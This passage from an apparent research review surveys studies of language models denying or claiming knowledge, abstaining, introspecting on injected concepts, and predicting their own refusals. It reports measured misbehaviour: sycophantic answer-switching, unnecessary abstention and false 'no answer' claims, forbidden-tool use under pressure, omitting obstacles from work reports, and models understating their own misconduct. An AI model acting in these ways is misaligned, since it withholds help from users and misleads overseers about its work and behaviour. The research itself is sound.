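Qian and colleagues used a version of this procedure in FinDendro, a set of 2,226 dated facts about the US economy between 1999 and 2026. It contains 1,353 monthly figures such as inflation and exchange rates, 540 month-end share prices, and 333 monthly records of whether the Federal Reserve raised, lowered or held its interest rate.

In one question, the model had to pick the right value from a list. In another, each value appeared twice, so the model could give it either as something it knew ("I know this value") or as a best guess ("I do not know this value"). The wrong values were close to the right one, in steps of about one typical monthly change.

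A model could still do well by repeating the previous month's figure, which would have been correct for 47% of the numerical facts. Qian and colleagues excluded those facts when they measured accuracy. They also gave the three outcomes for the Federal Reserve's rate equal weight, because the rate was unchanged in 78% of months. That left 1,340 "controlled" facts, on which guessing would score about 27%.

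| Model | Right on controlled facts | Claimed to know, all facts | Claimed to know, controlled facts | Right when it claimed to know | Right when it said it didn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | 45% | 95% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 28% | 36% | 65% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% | 29% | 83% | 34% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 43% | 48% | 52% | 58% | 29% |

The fourth column is calculated from the paper's separate figures for facts before and after each model's knowledge cutoff, because the paper's main comparison, 76% right against 38% claimed, uses two different sets of facts. On the controlled facts alone, GPT-5 claimed to know about 45%. Some of its right answers must also have been lucky guesses. If GPT-5 either knew a fact or guessed at random, it knew about 67% of the facts (0.67 + 0.33 × 0.27 = 0.76). The gap between what it knew and what it claimed to know then shrinks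 from 38 points to about 22.

The 61% also combines two groups of facts. GPT-5 said it did not know any of the 231 controlled facts from after September 2024, and those denials were justified, because it got 33% of them right, not far above guessing. But it also said it did not know 46% of the 1,109 earlier facts, and it got 75% of the ones it denied knowing right.

Llama-3.3-70B made the opposite error, claiming knowledge it lacked. Qian and colleagues date the end of a model's knowledge to the last quarter in which its accuracy stayed above the midpoint between chance and its 2015–2020 level. They date the end of its claims to the last quarter in which it claimed to know at least half as often as in 2015–2020. Llama's knowledge ended in the second quarter of 2021 and its claims in the first quarter of 2023, seven quarters later. A lower threshold still gives a gap of six or seven quarters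 for Llama, but it widens GPT-4o's gap from one quarter to six, so the GPT-4o estimate is much less reliable. GPT-5's knowledge and claims ended in the same quarter.

GPT-5 may rely partly on the date in a question when it says whether it knows the answer. It was right 34 percentage points more often when it claimed to know than when it didn't, but this gap shrank to 18 points among facts from the same period. For GPT-4o, the gap within periods was 39 points, so its claims were a better guide to which individual facts it knew.

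Qian and colleagues also told the models to assume it was the day before the month in question and to predict the figure. GPT-5 then said it already knew the outcome for 1% of facts, down from 39% without the date, while its accuracy barely changed (75% against 76%). This is a serious problem for anyone using a model to test an investment strategy on past data, because remembered prices would look like forecasts. The result is weaker evidence of false denial, because they had told GPT-5 to answer as it would have on that date, when nobody knew the outcome.

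### Whether a right pick counts as knowing

GPT-5 picked $55.51 from four possible closing prices for Intel in January 2021 while saying that it did not know the price. A person making the same pick might reasonably say that they didn't *know* it. GPT-5 denied knowledge most on share prices, where it answered 59% of the questions correctly and claimed to know 5% of the answers. On the Federal Reserve's decisions, which are easier to put into words and remember, the percentage answered correctly and the percentage claimed as known differed by at most 16 points in any of the four models.

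GPT-5 was 75% accurate on the earlier facts it denied knowing. These denials could be honest if it was about 75% sure of each fact and applied a strict standard, such as saying "I know" only when it is at least 90% sure. But the same average could equally come from a model that firmly knew about two-thirds of the facts and guessed at the rest, in which case about two-thirds of the denials were false.

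To tell these apart, a researcher could ask for the price several times without options. If GPT-5 answered $55.51 every time, it would know the price by any ordinary standard. Qian and colleagues asked each question only once, with options, so their results don't show how many of GPT-5's denials were false.

GPT-5 might also have inferred some figures from those for neighbouring months. Its 33% on later facts doesn't rule this out, since for most of those months it would have lacked the neighbouring figures too. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that their controls remove only the simplest strategy of this kind.

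Llama does worse under a stricter meaning of "know." It was right on only 58% of the facts it claimed to know, even when shown the answer options. Two smaller models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, claimed to know roughly 70% of all the facts but were right on only 36% and 37% of the controlled ones. "I know" was a less reliable claim from these models than from GPT-5, so a user can't trust it equally from all of them.

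### Adding and removing "Unknown"

A model may also abstain because the question includes that option. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave three models 1,000 logic puzzles. Every puzzle gave premises that settled whether a conclusion was true or false. When the researchers added "Unknown" as a third option, the models chose it 34.5% of the time and their accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points.

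The researchers then removed the option to abstain and asked the models again about the puzzles they had abstained on. The models got 66.1% right, where guessing would give 50%. If they either knew an answer or guessed at random, they knew about 32% of the answers (2 × 0.661 − 1), so about a third of the abstentions were unnecessary. Ling and colleagues describe the models as able to answer but denying it, which is too strong for the other two-thirds.

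The models' results varied a great deal. GPT-5.4-nano chose "Unknown" on 69.4% of the puzzles in one of the two collections, which the paper presents as its clearest case against genuine uncertainty. But when the option was removed, the model got only 52.5% of those puzzles right, which is indistinguishable from guessing, so most of these abstentions were probably justified. The highest score any model got on that measure was 83.4%.

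When the researchers asked whether an abstention was due to the model's own inability or to the puzzle having no answer, the models attributed it to the puzzle 94.6% to 100% of the time. This was always false, since every puzzle tested had an answer. But both collections also contain puzzles whose premises don't settle the answer, and "Unknown" is the official label for these. A model exposed to such puzzles may treat "Unknown" as having that meaning. Choosing it would then be a false denial that the answer follows from the premises, and attributing the abstention to the puzzle would repeat that denial.

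Replacing "Unknown" with an unrelated word, such as "Triangular" or "Cerulean", changed the abstention rate by at most 6.2 points. Ling and colleagues conclude that the models respond to the presence of an extra option, not its meaning. However, one model wrote that it would use "Cerulean" as "a placeholder for uncertainty", so it had apparently inferred the purpose of a third option in a true-or-false puzzle. Adding "Unknown" as an option had little effect on answers to ordinary multiple-choice questions about science and medicine.

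The models chose "Unknown" for 85.1% of the puzzles that had no answer. Counting "Unknown" as the "yes" response gives d′ = 1.44 and c = −0.32, which means the models could tell puzzles with an answer from those without one fairly well but leaned towards "Unknown". Since all the information was in the question, these results may not carry over to facts that a model has to remember.

### When a denial counts as an abstention

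Tests of abstention depend on what researchers count as abstaining. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 sets of questions, including more than 35,000 that a model should not answer directly. These questions may have no known answer, leave out necessary details, depend on opinion, rest on a false assumption or concern events after the model's training. It tested models that are now old, such as GPT-4o and o1. It found that extra training in reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average.

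Another language model, Llama 3.1 8B, judges whether each reply is an abstention. Its labels matched those of human markers on 88% of a sample. Its instructions count "I don't know" as an abstention, along with any reply that points out a mistaken assumption in the question. In the example they give, "Leopards don't have wings" counts as an abstention in reply to "Do leopards with wings fly faster than birds?", even though it commits to a claim and is a true denial.

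This rule makes sense for questions that rest on a mistake, because correcting the mistake is more helpful than a bare "I don't know". It causes problems when the assumption is true and the model denies it. Under the instructions, the judge also ignores whether a reply is accurate when assigning this label. The table applies the instructions to the Maduro case. Only the first row comes from the instructions, and the others are an interpretation of how they would apply.

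| Question | Reply | What the reply commits to | Likely label in AbstentionBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do leopards with wings fly faster than birds? | "Leopards don't have wings." | True denial | Abstention |
| Why did US forces capture Maduro? | "They never captured him." | False denial | Abstention |
| Did US forces capture Maduro? | "No, that didn't happen." | False denial | Direct answer |
| Did US forces capture Maduro? | "No, but my information ends in 2024." | False denial | Abstention |

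A false "that never happened" could therefore be mistaken for caution, depending on whether the question asks why an event happened or whether it did, and on whether the reply mentions a cutoff. If a question about recent events is labeled as one on which the model should abstain, the false denial would even raise the model's score. If the question is labeled as answerable, the same reply would count as excessive abstention. Kirichenko and colleagues measure excessive abstention, but their headline score leaves it out because it covers only the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains.

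A second judge checks whether answers are correct. According to the paper's main text, this check covers replies that don't abstain, so it would miss the false denial. The appendix instead describes it as covering questions that have an answer, which would catch the denial. The judge also sees a reference answer and may sometimes not label a plainly false reply as an abstention. Nobody seems to have tested how often this happens.

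Other papers use the same broad definition. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of abstention research, lists refuting the question as one of five ways to abstain. *AbstentionOPSD* (November 2026) still uses AbstentionBench's judge instructions.

*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) offers evidence that this could matter. Wagner took questions that people had asked on Reddit, about a quarter of which rest on a false assumption, and gave Llama-3.1-8B 120 of these and 120 sound ones. When simply asked to answer, the model never explicitly challenged a false assumption. When Wagner told it to point out any false assumption instead of answering, it challenged 74% of the false assumptions, but also 57% of the sound questions. In one reply, it said that Neosporin, an antibiotic ointment, is not an antibiotic.

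Under AbstentionBench's rule, Llama's success rate on the faulty questions would have risen from 0% to 74%, although many of the responses newly counted as abstentions denied things that are true. Qwen2.5-7B did even worse, challenging 76% of the false assumptions and 78% of the sound questions. Even when an assumption was false, only about half of Llama's explicit challenges matched the reference correction, though the automatic comparison probably missed some valid ones.

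Kirichenko and colleagues had more success with a similar instruction that listed situations in which a model should abstain. It increased abstention with little increase in needless abstention. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because Wagner's models were small, and the sound and faulty questions came from the same forum and were hard to tell apart.

### "I can't" and "nobody can"

Saying that a question has no answer when it does have one is a false denial, even though it sounds like an abstention. A user who is told "I don't know the answer" can still look it up or ask a better-informed model, but a user who is told "this question has no answer" has no reason to keep looking.

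A single confidence score can't separate these cases well. Wagner tested five small models on questions with and without answers, and computed a score from the probabilities each model gave to the words of its own reply. The score ranked a right answer above a wrong one 64% to 84% of the time, depending on the model. It ranked an answerable question above an unanswerable one only 54% to 67% of the time, where chance is 50%. On the Reddit questions, it was close to chance at detecting false assumptions. The models' internal activity contained a better signal, but users don't see it.

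Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, tested the distinction directly. Their benchmark, UA-Bench, has more than 3,500 questions, and models must either answer each one or choose one of two labels. "Data Uncertain" means the question is ambiguous or lacks necessary information. "Model Uncertain" means the question has an answer the model can't reach. "Data Uncertain" is always the right label for an unanswerable question, while "Model Uncertain" is right for any answerable question that the model being tested fails to answer correctly.

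Each label has an F1 score, which is high only if a model usually uses the label when it should and seldom when it shouldn't. On questions of knowledge, Gemini 3 Flash scored 72.0 for recognising faulty questions and 29.0 for recognising its own limits. Claude Sonnet 4's scores were closer together, at 74.2 and 67.4.

One question was about which phrase an editor had removed from Wikipedia's "Dragon" page on a leap day before 2008. Models often called this question "vague" or "unverifiable", although it has a definite answer that few people would know. They also made the reverse mistake, as with a puzzle about two chocolate makers that left out how much either of them made. The models introduced algebraic symbols for the missing amounts, then attributed their failure to find them to their own lack of ability.

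Reasoning at length before answering sometimes made models worse at recognising their own limits. On mathematical problems, the version of Qwen3-235B that reasons this way scored 0.0 on this ability, against 84.8 for the version that doesn't, although their accuracy was almost the same (80.0% and 78.9%). Ren and colleagues suggest that models trained to reason expect every problem to have a solution, and so blame the question when they fail. But a score of 0.0 shows only that the model never correctly used the label "Model Uncertain". It might have called the problems faulty or given wrong answers, and either would produce the same score. GPT-5 mini, which also reasons before answering, scored 89.5, so the problem isn't common to all such models.

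### How the newest models score

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis launched *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test that counts wrong answers and abstentions separately. It consists of difficult factual questions about subjects such as law, health and software. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so abstaining neither gains nor loses points. The "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all questions the model did not get right.

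Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with a net score of 54, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Carbon's hallucination rate is 11%, and Fable's accuracy is 68%. Combined with the net scores, these figures are enough to work out how Carbon's and Fable's answers divide.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partly right or not answered | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | about 5% | about 37% | 54 |
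| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 |

Fable gives about 9 more right answers per hundred questions than Carbon, but also about 17 more wrong ones. Fable is therefore the better choice only if the harm from a wrong answer is less than about half the benefit of a right one.

The list of leaders shows only the top three on each measure, and neither Claude Fable 5.2 nor OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is among them. On the previous version of the test, GPT-6 Astra led with 44, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 43, according to Artificial Analysis. Scores have risen quickly since Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced the test that November, when even the best models scored only slightly above 0.

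Better scores have not always come from fewer wrong answers. Artificial Analysis (2026) attributed Claude Fable 5's record score in June to the extent of its knowledge rather than a low hallucination rate. Claude Opus 5 scored 7 points higher than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, but The Decoder reports that it also answered more often when uncertain. Its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%.

A low hallucination rate can be misleading too. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on the previous version of the test, at 1%, presumably because it declined to answer almost everything it didn't know. Gemini 4 Argon now has the lowest, at 4%. AA-Omniscience doesn't ask the questions again without the option to abstain, so its scores can't show how many of their unanswered questions Argon or Carbon could have got right.

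## Testing what a model says about its own words, states and behaviour

The right answer to a question about a model has to come from the experiment, because it can't be looked up in published statistics as US inflation can. A researcher can keep the transcript to check what a model says it wrote, or alter its internal activity in a known way before asking about its state. To check what it says about its behaviour, the researcher can put it in the same situation many times and count what it does.

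### Which words were the model's own

*Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* gave six open models a test much like the one Garrison and colleagues gave to people. In half of a series of word pairs, the models saw both words and copied the second. In the other half, they saw the first word and a blank, which they filled with a word of their own. After the last pair, the researchers showed the first word of each pair again and asked whether the second had been "external" (supplied) or "internal" (the model's own). The test had a short version with 10 pairs and a long version with 20. In half of the runs, the models received feedback on each answer.

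The table treats "internal" as the "yes" answer, so a positive c indicates a bias towards denying that words are the model's own. The values of d′ and c are rough because they come from applying the standard formulas to averages across all six models.

| | Supplied words attributed correctly | Own words attributed correctly | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without feedback | 76% | 38% | 0.4 | +0.5 |
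| With feedback | 57% | 57% | 0.3 | 0.0 |

Without feedback, the models falsely denied producing 62% of their own words and falsely claimed to have produced 24% of the supplied ones. The same models had recognised all their own words when the question came right after each pair, so the delay made them less accurate.

The paper presents the gap between 76% and 38% as an advantage for supplied words, in line with the source monitoring framework. But a habit of answering "external" would produce the same gap, since it raises accuracy on supplied words and lowers it on the model's own. Habit seems the better explanation for most of the models, whose d′ was close to 0. Google's Gemma 3 27B labelled all its own words as external in 376 of 400 runs and all of them as its own in the other 24, so it apparently didn't judge them one by one. Llama 3.3 did much better, with a d′ of 2.0 on the short version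 and 1.6 on the long one.

The models' input contained the whole conversation, including the blanks they had filled, so a careful reader of that text could have answered every question correctly without relying on memory. However, the researchers left the maximum length of this text at the software's default, so the earliest pairs may have dropped out of any conversation that exceeded it. The models were also fairly small, mostly between 12 and 70 billion parameters, and larger or newer ones may do better.

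Some of the apparent errors may be due to the marking. If a model saw "bread" and wrote "toast", the researchers counted "toast" as supplied, although "internal" would be a defensible answer. This can't explain the main result, which concerns words the models did make up.

### What feedback changed

Feedback removed the average bias towards "external" but did not raise the average d′, so it seems to have affected the models' preference for one answer more than their ability to tell the words apart. However, the results varied widely between models.

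Llama 3.3's d′ rose from 2.01 to 2.28 on the short version. With only five words of each kind, the correction for perfect scores limits d′ to about 2.8, so Llama was doing well. But its Type 2 area fell to 0.34, which means a wrong answer usually had higher confidence than a right one.

That figure leaves out all of Llama's perfect runs, because researchers can calculate the area only for runs with at least one error. Among supplied words alone, Llama's confidence became a better guide to accuracy. The paper attributes the low overall figure to a difference in confidence between the two kinds of word. A model that is less sure about one kind but more often right about it can get a low area even if its confidence is useful within each kind.

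The smallest Gemma model, with 12 billion parameters, tended to deny writing its own words and to claim the supplied ones. Its d′ on the short version fell to −0.95. Being wrong this consistently requires information about the right answer, as it does for people who score well below chance in a forced choice. Someone who knew about the reversal could have corrected many of the model's answers by swapping them. The experiment doesn't show why feedback had this effect.

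### Noticing an implanted concept

There is no transcript of a model's internal state, but an experimenter can change that state and ask the model about the change. A language model computes its next token in a series of steps called layers, and the numbers it produces at each layer are its *activations*. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) recorded a model's activations for the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words, leaving a pattern associated with bread. Adding this pattern to the model's activations while it processes another text is called *concept injection*. If the addition is strong enough, the model starts to talk about bread.

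Lindsey told several Claude models that a researcher might inject a "thought" and asked whether they detected one and what it was about. An answer counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept, because a model that mentioned the concept first could have inferred the injection from its own reply.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. When Lindsey injected nothing, the released Claude models gave no false alarms in 100 trials. Counting only full successes as hits gives a d′ of roughly 1.7 and a c of roughly +1.7. That bias towards "no" is nearly as strong as G.Y.'s when he answered yes or no about lights in his blind field. These values are approximate because they depend on the correction for a false-alarm rate of 0. The 20% may be slightly too high, because it comes from the injection layer and strength that worked best out of many.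 However, it excludes any trials in which the model noticed something but named the wrong concept.

The bias seems to depend on training. Models trained only to continue text, and not yet trained as assistants, had a fairly high rate of false alarms and no net success. Some versions that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusing requests also gave many false alarms. Other models may therefore not share the released models' absence of false alarms.

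The wording of the question also matters. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" without explaining the experiment, injection raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of 50 answers gave any sign that the model had recognised the injection. Counting every "yes" as a detection would therefore greatly overestimate what the model could report.

### Right about the injection, wrong about the concept

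*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the test with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the layers where detection worked best, Qwen reported an injection in 54% of its coherent answers and Llama in 32%. Neither named the right concept more than 14% of the time at any layer. There were no false alarms in 80 trials without injection.

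Qwen named "apple" in 75% of its wrong guesses, whatever concept the researchers had injected. It also gives "apple" a 97% probability when asked simply to "name a word", so it may fall back on a stock example when it has nothing better. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual without detecting what it is, and then confabulate the content. If the injected concept was justice, the answer "Yes, a thought about apples" therefore needs two codes, one for the true claim that there was an injection and one for the false claim about its content.

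Even a correct name is weak evidence that the model detected the concept, because the injection makes the word more likely to appear in the answer. In another experiment, the researchers put the concept's name in the model's earlier reply in place of "Ok." This raised Qwen's rate of correct naming by up to 18 percentage points and its rate of detection by up to 11. The model apparently relied on the visible word more for naming the concept than for detecting that anything was wrong.

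The "yes" answers need a better control than trials without injection. An injection might give the model evidence of a disturbance, but it might also lower the criterion for saying "yes" to odd questions. Lindsey checked for this with ordinary questions whose correct answer was no, and found no increase in "yes" answers. Lederman and Mahowald also found little effect on such questions, but they tried stranger ones too. At one setting, an injected Qwen said that it felt as though it had hands in 29% of its coherent answers, and said yes to a question about Donald Trump injecting thoughts into a cow in 16%. It said yes to the real question more often than to either of these, so a lower criterion does not fully explain its "yes" answers at that setting. At many other layers, however, Qwen was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say so about itself, so its "yes"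 at those layers is not evidence of self-knowledge.

### When the same question gets a "no"

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected a concept into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B during one turn of a conversation, stopped the injection, and then asked the model whether it had happened. The model almost always denied it, giving "yes" a probability of 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% without one. When they added a document explaining how a model might have access to its earlier activations, the probability of "yes" rose to 39.9% after an injection, but only to 0.8% without one.

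If these probabilities are treated as rates, the document raised d′ (sensitivity) from about 0.1 to 2.2 and lowered c (bias against saying yes) from 2.8 to 1.3. The model became better at reporting whether there had been an injection, as well as readier to say yes, since greater readiness alone would have produced many more false alarms. Its middle layers had favoured "yes" after an injection even when its answer was no.

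The same document had the opposite effect on Llama-3.3-70B, lowering its accuracy from 75% to 38%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Injection also changed Qwen's answers to some confusing factual questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 26 points. So explaining the experiment can turn false denials into correct answers, but a researcher has to check the effect on each model.

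Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, found no such ability in eight smaller open models (0.5 to 15 billion parameters). Ferrara altered part of each model's internal activity in some runs but not others, and asked whether anything had changed. The answers distinguished the two kinds of run no better than chance. A model trained for this task passed almost perfectly, which suggests that the test was sensitive enough. The models' size may explain why these results differ from those of the other studies, but Ferrara also used different methods to alter the models' activity, so the results are not directly comparable.

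One of Ferrara's models, Qwen2.5-7B, gave the same yes-or-no answer every time, but it stated lower confidence when its activity had been altered. In a randomly chosen pair of one altered and one unaltered run, confidence would be lower in the altered run about 65% of the time. In models, as in people, asking for confidence after a yes-or-no answer can therefore reveal information that the answer leaves out.

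### The "bread" test

Lindsey also tested whether a model could tell its own words from words someone else had written in its reply. The model read a sentence and had to say the first word that came to mind. Lindsey then wrote the reply in the model's place, using a word unrelated to the sentence, such as "bread", and asked in the next turn whether the model had meant to say that or whether it was an accident.

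Claude Opus 4.1 called "bread" an accident. This denial of intent was true, because the word had been inserted into the model's turn, although the transcript showed it as the model's own. Lindsey then repeated the test, but injected the pattern for bread into the activations *before* the inserted word. This time the model said it had meant "bread" and made up a reason for having thought of it. The text was the same both times, so the model can't have based its answer on the text alone.

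Injecting the concept only when the model read the follow-up question did not have a similar effect. The timing suggests that the model compares the word in the transcript with what its earlier activations had prepared it to say, and disowns the word if the two don't match. This mechanism appears to be separate from the one that detects injected concepts, because the two tests worked best at different layers. Understanding how these circuits work would not show how accurate the model's answers are.

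A denial such as "I didn't mean to say that" resembles the lack-of-knowledge inference. The model finds no sign that it was about to say "bread" and concludes that it did not choose the word. This works well for a word that the model would almost never produce. But chatbots normally pick each token partly at random, so a model can produce an unlikely word that nobody inserted and might later deny having meant it. Lindsey's test used inserted words, so it does not show how often this happens. The test does show that a model can also be wrong when it accepts a word as its own, because an experimenter who plants the right concept can make it claim that it meant to say an inserted word.

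The later paper *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, by Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, found that newer models can sometimes recognise text that others have inserted into their earlier replies, but often miss it.

### Predicting refusals

Predicting behaviour is a harder test than recognising a word, because the model has to describe something it has not yet done. In Gondil's study, four models predicted whether they would refuse each of 300 requests, in three wordings. The requests ranged from plainly harmless to plainly harmful.

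A model that says "No, I won't refuse" and then refuses has made a false denial about its own behaviour. The last two columns can be calculated from the reported d′ and c.

| Model | d′ | c | Accuracy | Refusals it denied in advance | Refusals it wrongly predicted, as a share of requests it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.51 | −0.42 | 93.0% | about 1% | about 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.25 | +0.33 | 95.7% | about 10% | about 3% |
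| GPT-5.2 | 2.40 | +0.18 | 88.9% | about 15% | about 8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.29 | −0.86 | 80.0% | about 1% | about 22% |

Sonnet 4.5 was the most accurate of the four models, but it failed to predict about one in ten of its refusals, while the older Sonnet 4 predicted nearly all of its own. Sonnet 4.5 was more accurate because it wrongly predicted refusal much less often, and most requests did not lead to a refusal. Someone relying on a model's prediction that it will comply might still prefer Sonnet 4.

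Llama's d′ is probably too high. It implies that Llama wrongly predicted a refusal for 22% of the requests it answered, but Gondil also reports that Llama was wrong about 31% of the requests it consistently answered. The two figures can't both be right, although either would indicate a strong bias towards predicting refusal.

All four models did worse on borderline requests, which Gondil attributes to real uncertainty in their behaviour. Each request had three wordings, and in a typical borderline case the model refused one or two of them. Always predicting the model's more common response to each of these requests would be right about 67% of the time. GPT-5.2 did about as well as this, predicting its own responses correctly 66% of the time on requests it usually complied with and 69% on those it usually refused. Sonnet 4.5 scored 78% and 79%, which suggests that it could foresee some of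 the effects of the wording.

These results are good, but they don't establish self-knowledge. A person who had never used Claude could guess that it would answer a question about the history of chemistry and refuse to help build a bomb. To show that a model knows something about *itself*, a study has to compare the model's predictions with those of someone who knows only how such models usually behave.

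### Strangers to themselves

*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) made that comparison using nine existing tests of behaviour and twelve model entries, some of which were the same model with different reasoning settings. One test measured sycophancy. The model answered multiple-choice questions in many school and university subjects, a user insisted on another option, and the researchers counted how often the model abandoned a correct answer. They then asked the model to predict this rate for each subject.

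Their main measure is the correlation between the predicted and measured rates. The correlation is 1 if the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the behaviour and 0 if they are unrelated to it. A model that gives the same prediction every time also scores 0. Another test in the table, PropensityBench, puts a model under growing pressure and records whether it uses a forbidden tool instead of a safe one.

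| Information | Question | Average over tests | Sycophancy | PropensityBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description only | How often would you do this? | +0.04 | +0.03 | 0.00 |
| Description only | In which of two situations would you be likelier to do it? | +0.22 | +0.20 | +0.21 |
| Description only | How often would capable AI agents do it? | +0.16 | +0.19 | +0.26 |
| Exact test items | How often would you do this? | +0.24 | +0.37 | +0.06 |
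| Exact test items | How often would capable AI agents do it? | +0.28 | +0.43 | +0.43 |

When asked directly about themselves, the models gave almost no useful information. Showing them the exact test items helped, but asking about AI agents in general then worked just as well, since the difference between +0.24 and +0.28 could easily be due to chance. The average of other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better (+0.35) than its own answers did.

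When given the exact items, the models' answers also matched other models' behaviour almost as well as their own (+0.25 against +0.27). Blandfort and Pawar conclude that a model's description of itself is mostly a description of AI assistants in general. This result means little where models behave alike. On a test of factual knowledge, they estimate that only about 4% of the reliable variation was specific to a model, which left almost nothing distinctive to predict. But on two tests of following company policy, most of the variation was specific to each model, and the models predicted it poorly.

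### "Never" as a false denial

When asked directly about sycophancy and the behaviours tested in PropensityBench, models almost always denied them. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, predicted that it would abandon a correct answer 0% of the time in every subject. A prediction of 0% means the behaviour never happens, so it is a false denial wherever the behaviour does happen.

The correlation can't reveal this kind of error. A model that always answers 0% gets the same score as one that guesses at random, although the first may just be avoiding any higher estimate of its own misconduct. The average difference between predicted and measured rates is more informative, and plays a similar role to c. When models predicted their own behaviour from a description, their predictions were 19 percentage points too low on average, and 42 points too low on PropensityBench.

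The paired comparison is a forced choice, so a reluctance to admit misconduct affects both options equally. It recovered some information that the direct question missed. But questions about AI agents in general recovered about as much on these two tests, so the denials probably concealed general knowledge about such agents. Comparing two situations may also be easier than estimating a rate.

Models predicted more favourable results when the question named them than when it asked about AI agents in general. On tests where a high rate is harmful, models that saw only a description predicted rates 15 points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. They predicted higher rates for themselves on the test of factual knowledge, where a high score is good, so a general tendency to give low numbers would not explain both results.

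It is harder to tell whether the models deny misconduct despite having accurate information about their behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar tried a method from surveys on sensitive subjects, in which respondents say only how many of the behaviours in a list they would engage in. Researchers add the sensitive behaviour to some lists and compare the totals to estimate its rate, so no respondent has to admit to it. In four tests with six of the smaller models, the method recovered no useful information. This is evidence against the idea that the models would have answered accurately if they could do so discreetly, but it doesn't rule out concealment.

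Some denials, such as "I would never do that", were also correct as far as the test could show. In scenarios about blackmail, leaking company secrets and letting someone die, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 did nothing harmful in 20 attempts at each of 24 versions. Blandfort and Pawar had to leave these cases out of the correlations, because a correlation can't be calculated when behaviour never varies. The low average correlations therefore describe only models whose behaviour varied, and don't show how often a model's "never" is wrong.

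### Obstacles that go unmentioned

A model can also mislead a user about its work without answering any question wrongly. For example, it may hand in a report without mentioning that a file it needed was missing. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) has a section called "Blocker Deception", where a blocker is an obstacle that stops the work. But an omission alone can't show that a model meant to deceive.

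If the model does not mention the missing file, it has not answered whether anything went wrong, so the omission is neither a denial nor an abstention. A user may still conclude that nothing went wrong. If the model also writes that it checked the file, it has made a false claim, which the researcher should code separately.

A test that asks only yes-or-no questions would miss cases where a model leaves a problem out of its report. Asking "Did anything stop you from finishing?" might also prompt the model to mention a problem it would otherwise have left out. The researcher should therefore plant a known obstacle, check whether the model's report mentions it, and only then ask the question, counting a "no" as a false denial.

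## Finding the cause of a false denial

Suppose a chatbot recommended ibuprofen early in a long conversation but answers "No" when the user asks whether it did. The transcript proves that the denial is false but doesn't explain it. There are at least four possible causes:

1. The information is absent. The conversation has grown so long that the recommendation has dropped out of the text the model is working from.
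2. The information is present, but the criterion is too strict. The recommendation was vague, and the model says yes only when the evidence is much stronger.
3. The model credits the information to the wrong source. It has the advice about ibuprofen but attributes it to the user.
4. The "no" is a learned phrase. Training taught the model to say that it doesn't give medical advice, and it says so whatever the transcript contains.

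These causes need different remedies. Giving the model more of the conversation would help with the first cause but not the fourth. The causes can also combine, since a model that has learned to deny giving medical advice may still confirm that it gave some when the evidence is overwhelming.

### Tests that separate the causes

The table gives the result expected for each cause. Every test needs false items, such as medicines the chatbot never recommended, as well as true ones.

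| Test | Information absent | Criterion too strict | Wrong source | Learned phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice between a true and a false item | At chance | Above chance | Above chance on what someone said, but not on who said it | Above chance |
| Rewording the question | No reliable improvement | "Yes" may become more common for true and false items alike | Still wrong when the question is about the source | "No" disappears when the question no longer prompts the phrase |
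| Changing "you" to "an AI" | No improvement | Little change | Little change | "No" becomes much rarer |
| Reading internal activity | No difference between true and false items | A difference too small to produce a "yes" | The content is there, but the sign of its source is missing or wrong | A clear difference that the answer doesn't follow |
| Altering internal activity | No improvement unless the change supplies the information | Stronger evidence eventually produces a "yes" | Changing the sign of the source changes who gets the credit | Stronger evidence has no effect, but removing what produces the phrase does |

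A strict criterion and a learned phrase are the hardest causes to tell apart, because in both cases the model still has the information and can answer correctly when forced to choose. But a model with a strict criterion will stop denying what it said once the evidence is strong enough. If the chatbot recommended ibuprofen ten times and still denies it, a learned phrase is the more likely cause.

Changing "you" to "an AI" works best when both questions have the same true answer, as with "Did you recommend ibuprofen?" and "Did the AI in this conversation recommend ibuprofen?" If the second question is about AI systems in general, a better answer may reflect only general knowledge, as Blandfort and Pawar found for predictions of behaviour.

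To read internal activity, researchers often train a *probe*, a simple program that tries to predict something, such as whether an item is true, from a model's activations. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but not that the model uses it. To test that, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the answer changes. If *x* is the list of activations at one layer and *d* is a pattern of length 1, they can strengthen the pattern or remove it:

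strengthened: *x* + α*d*

removed: *x* − (*x* · *d*)*d*

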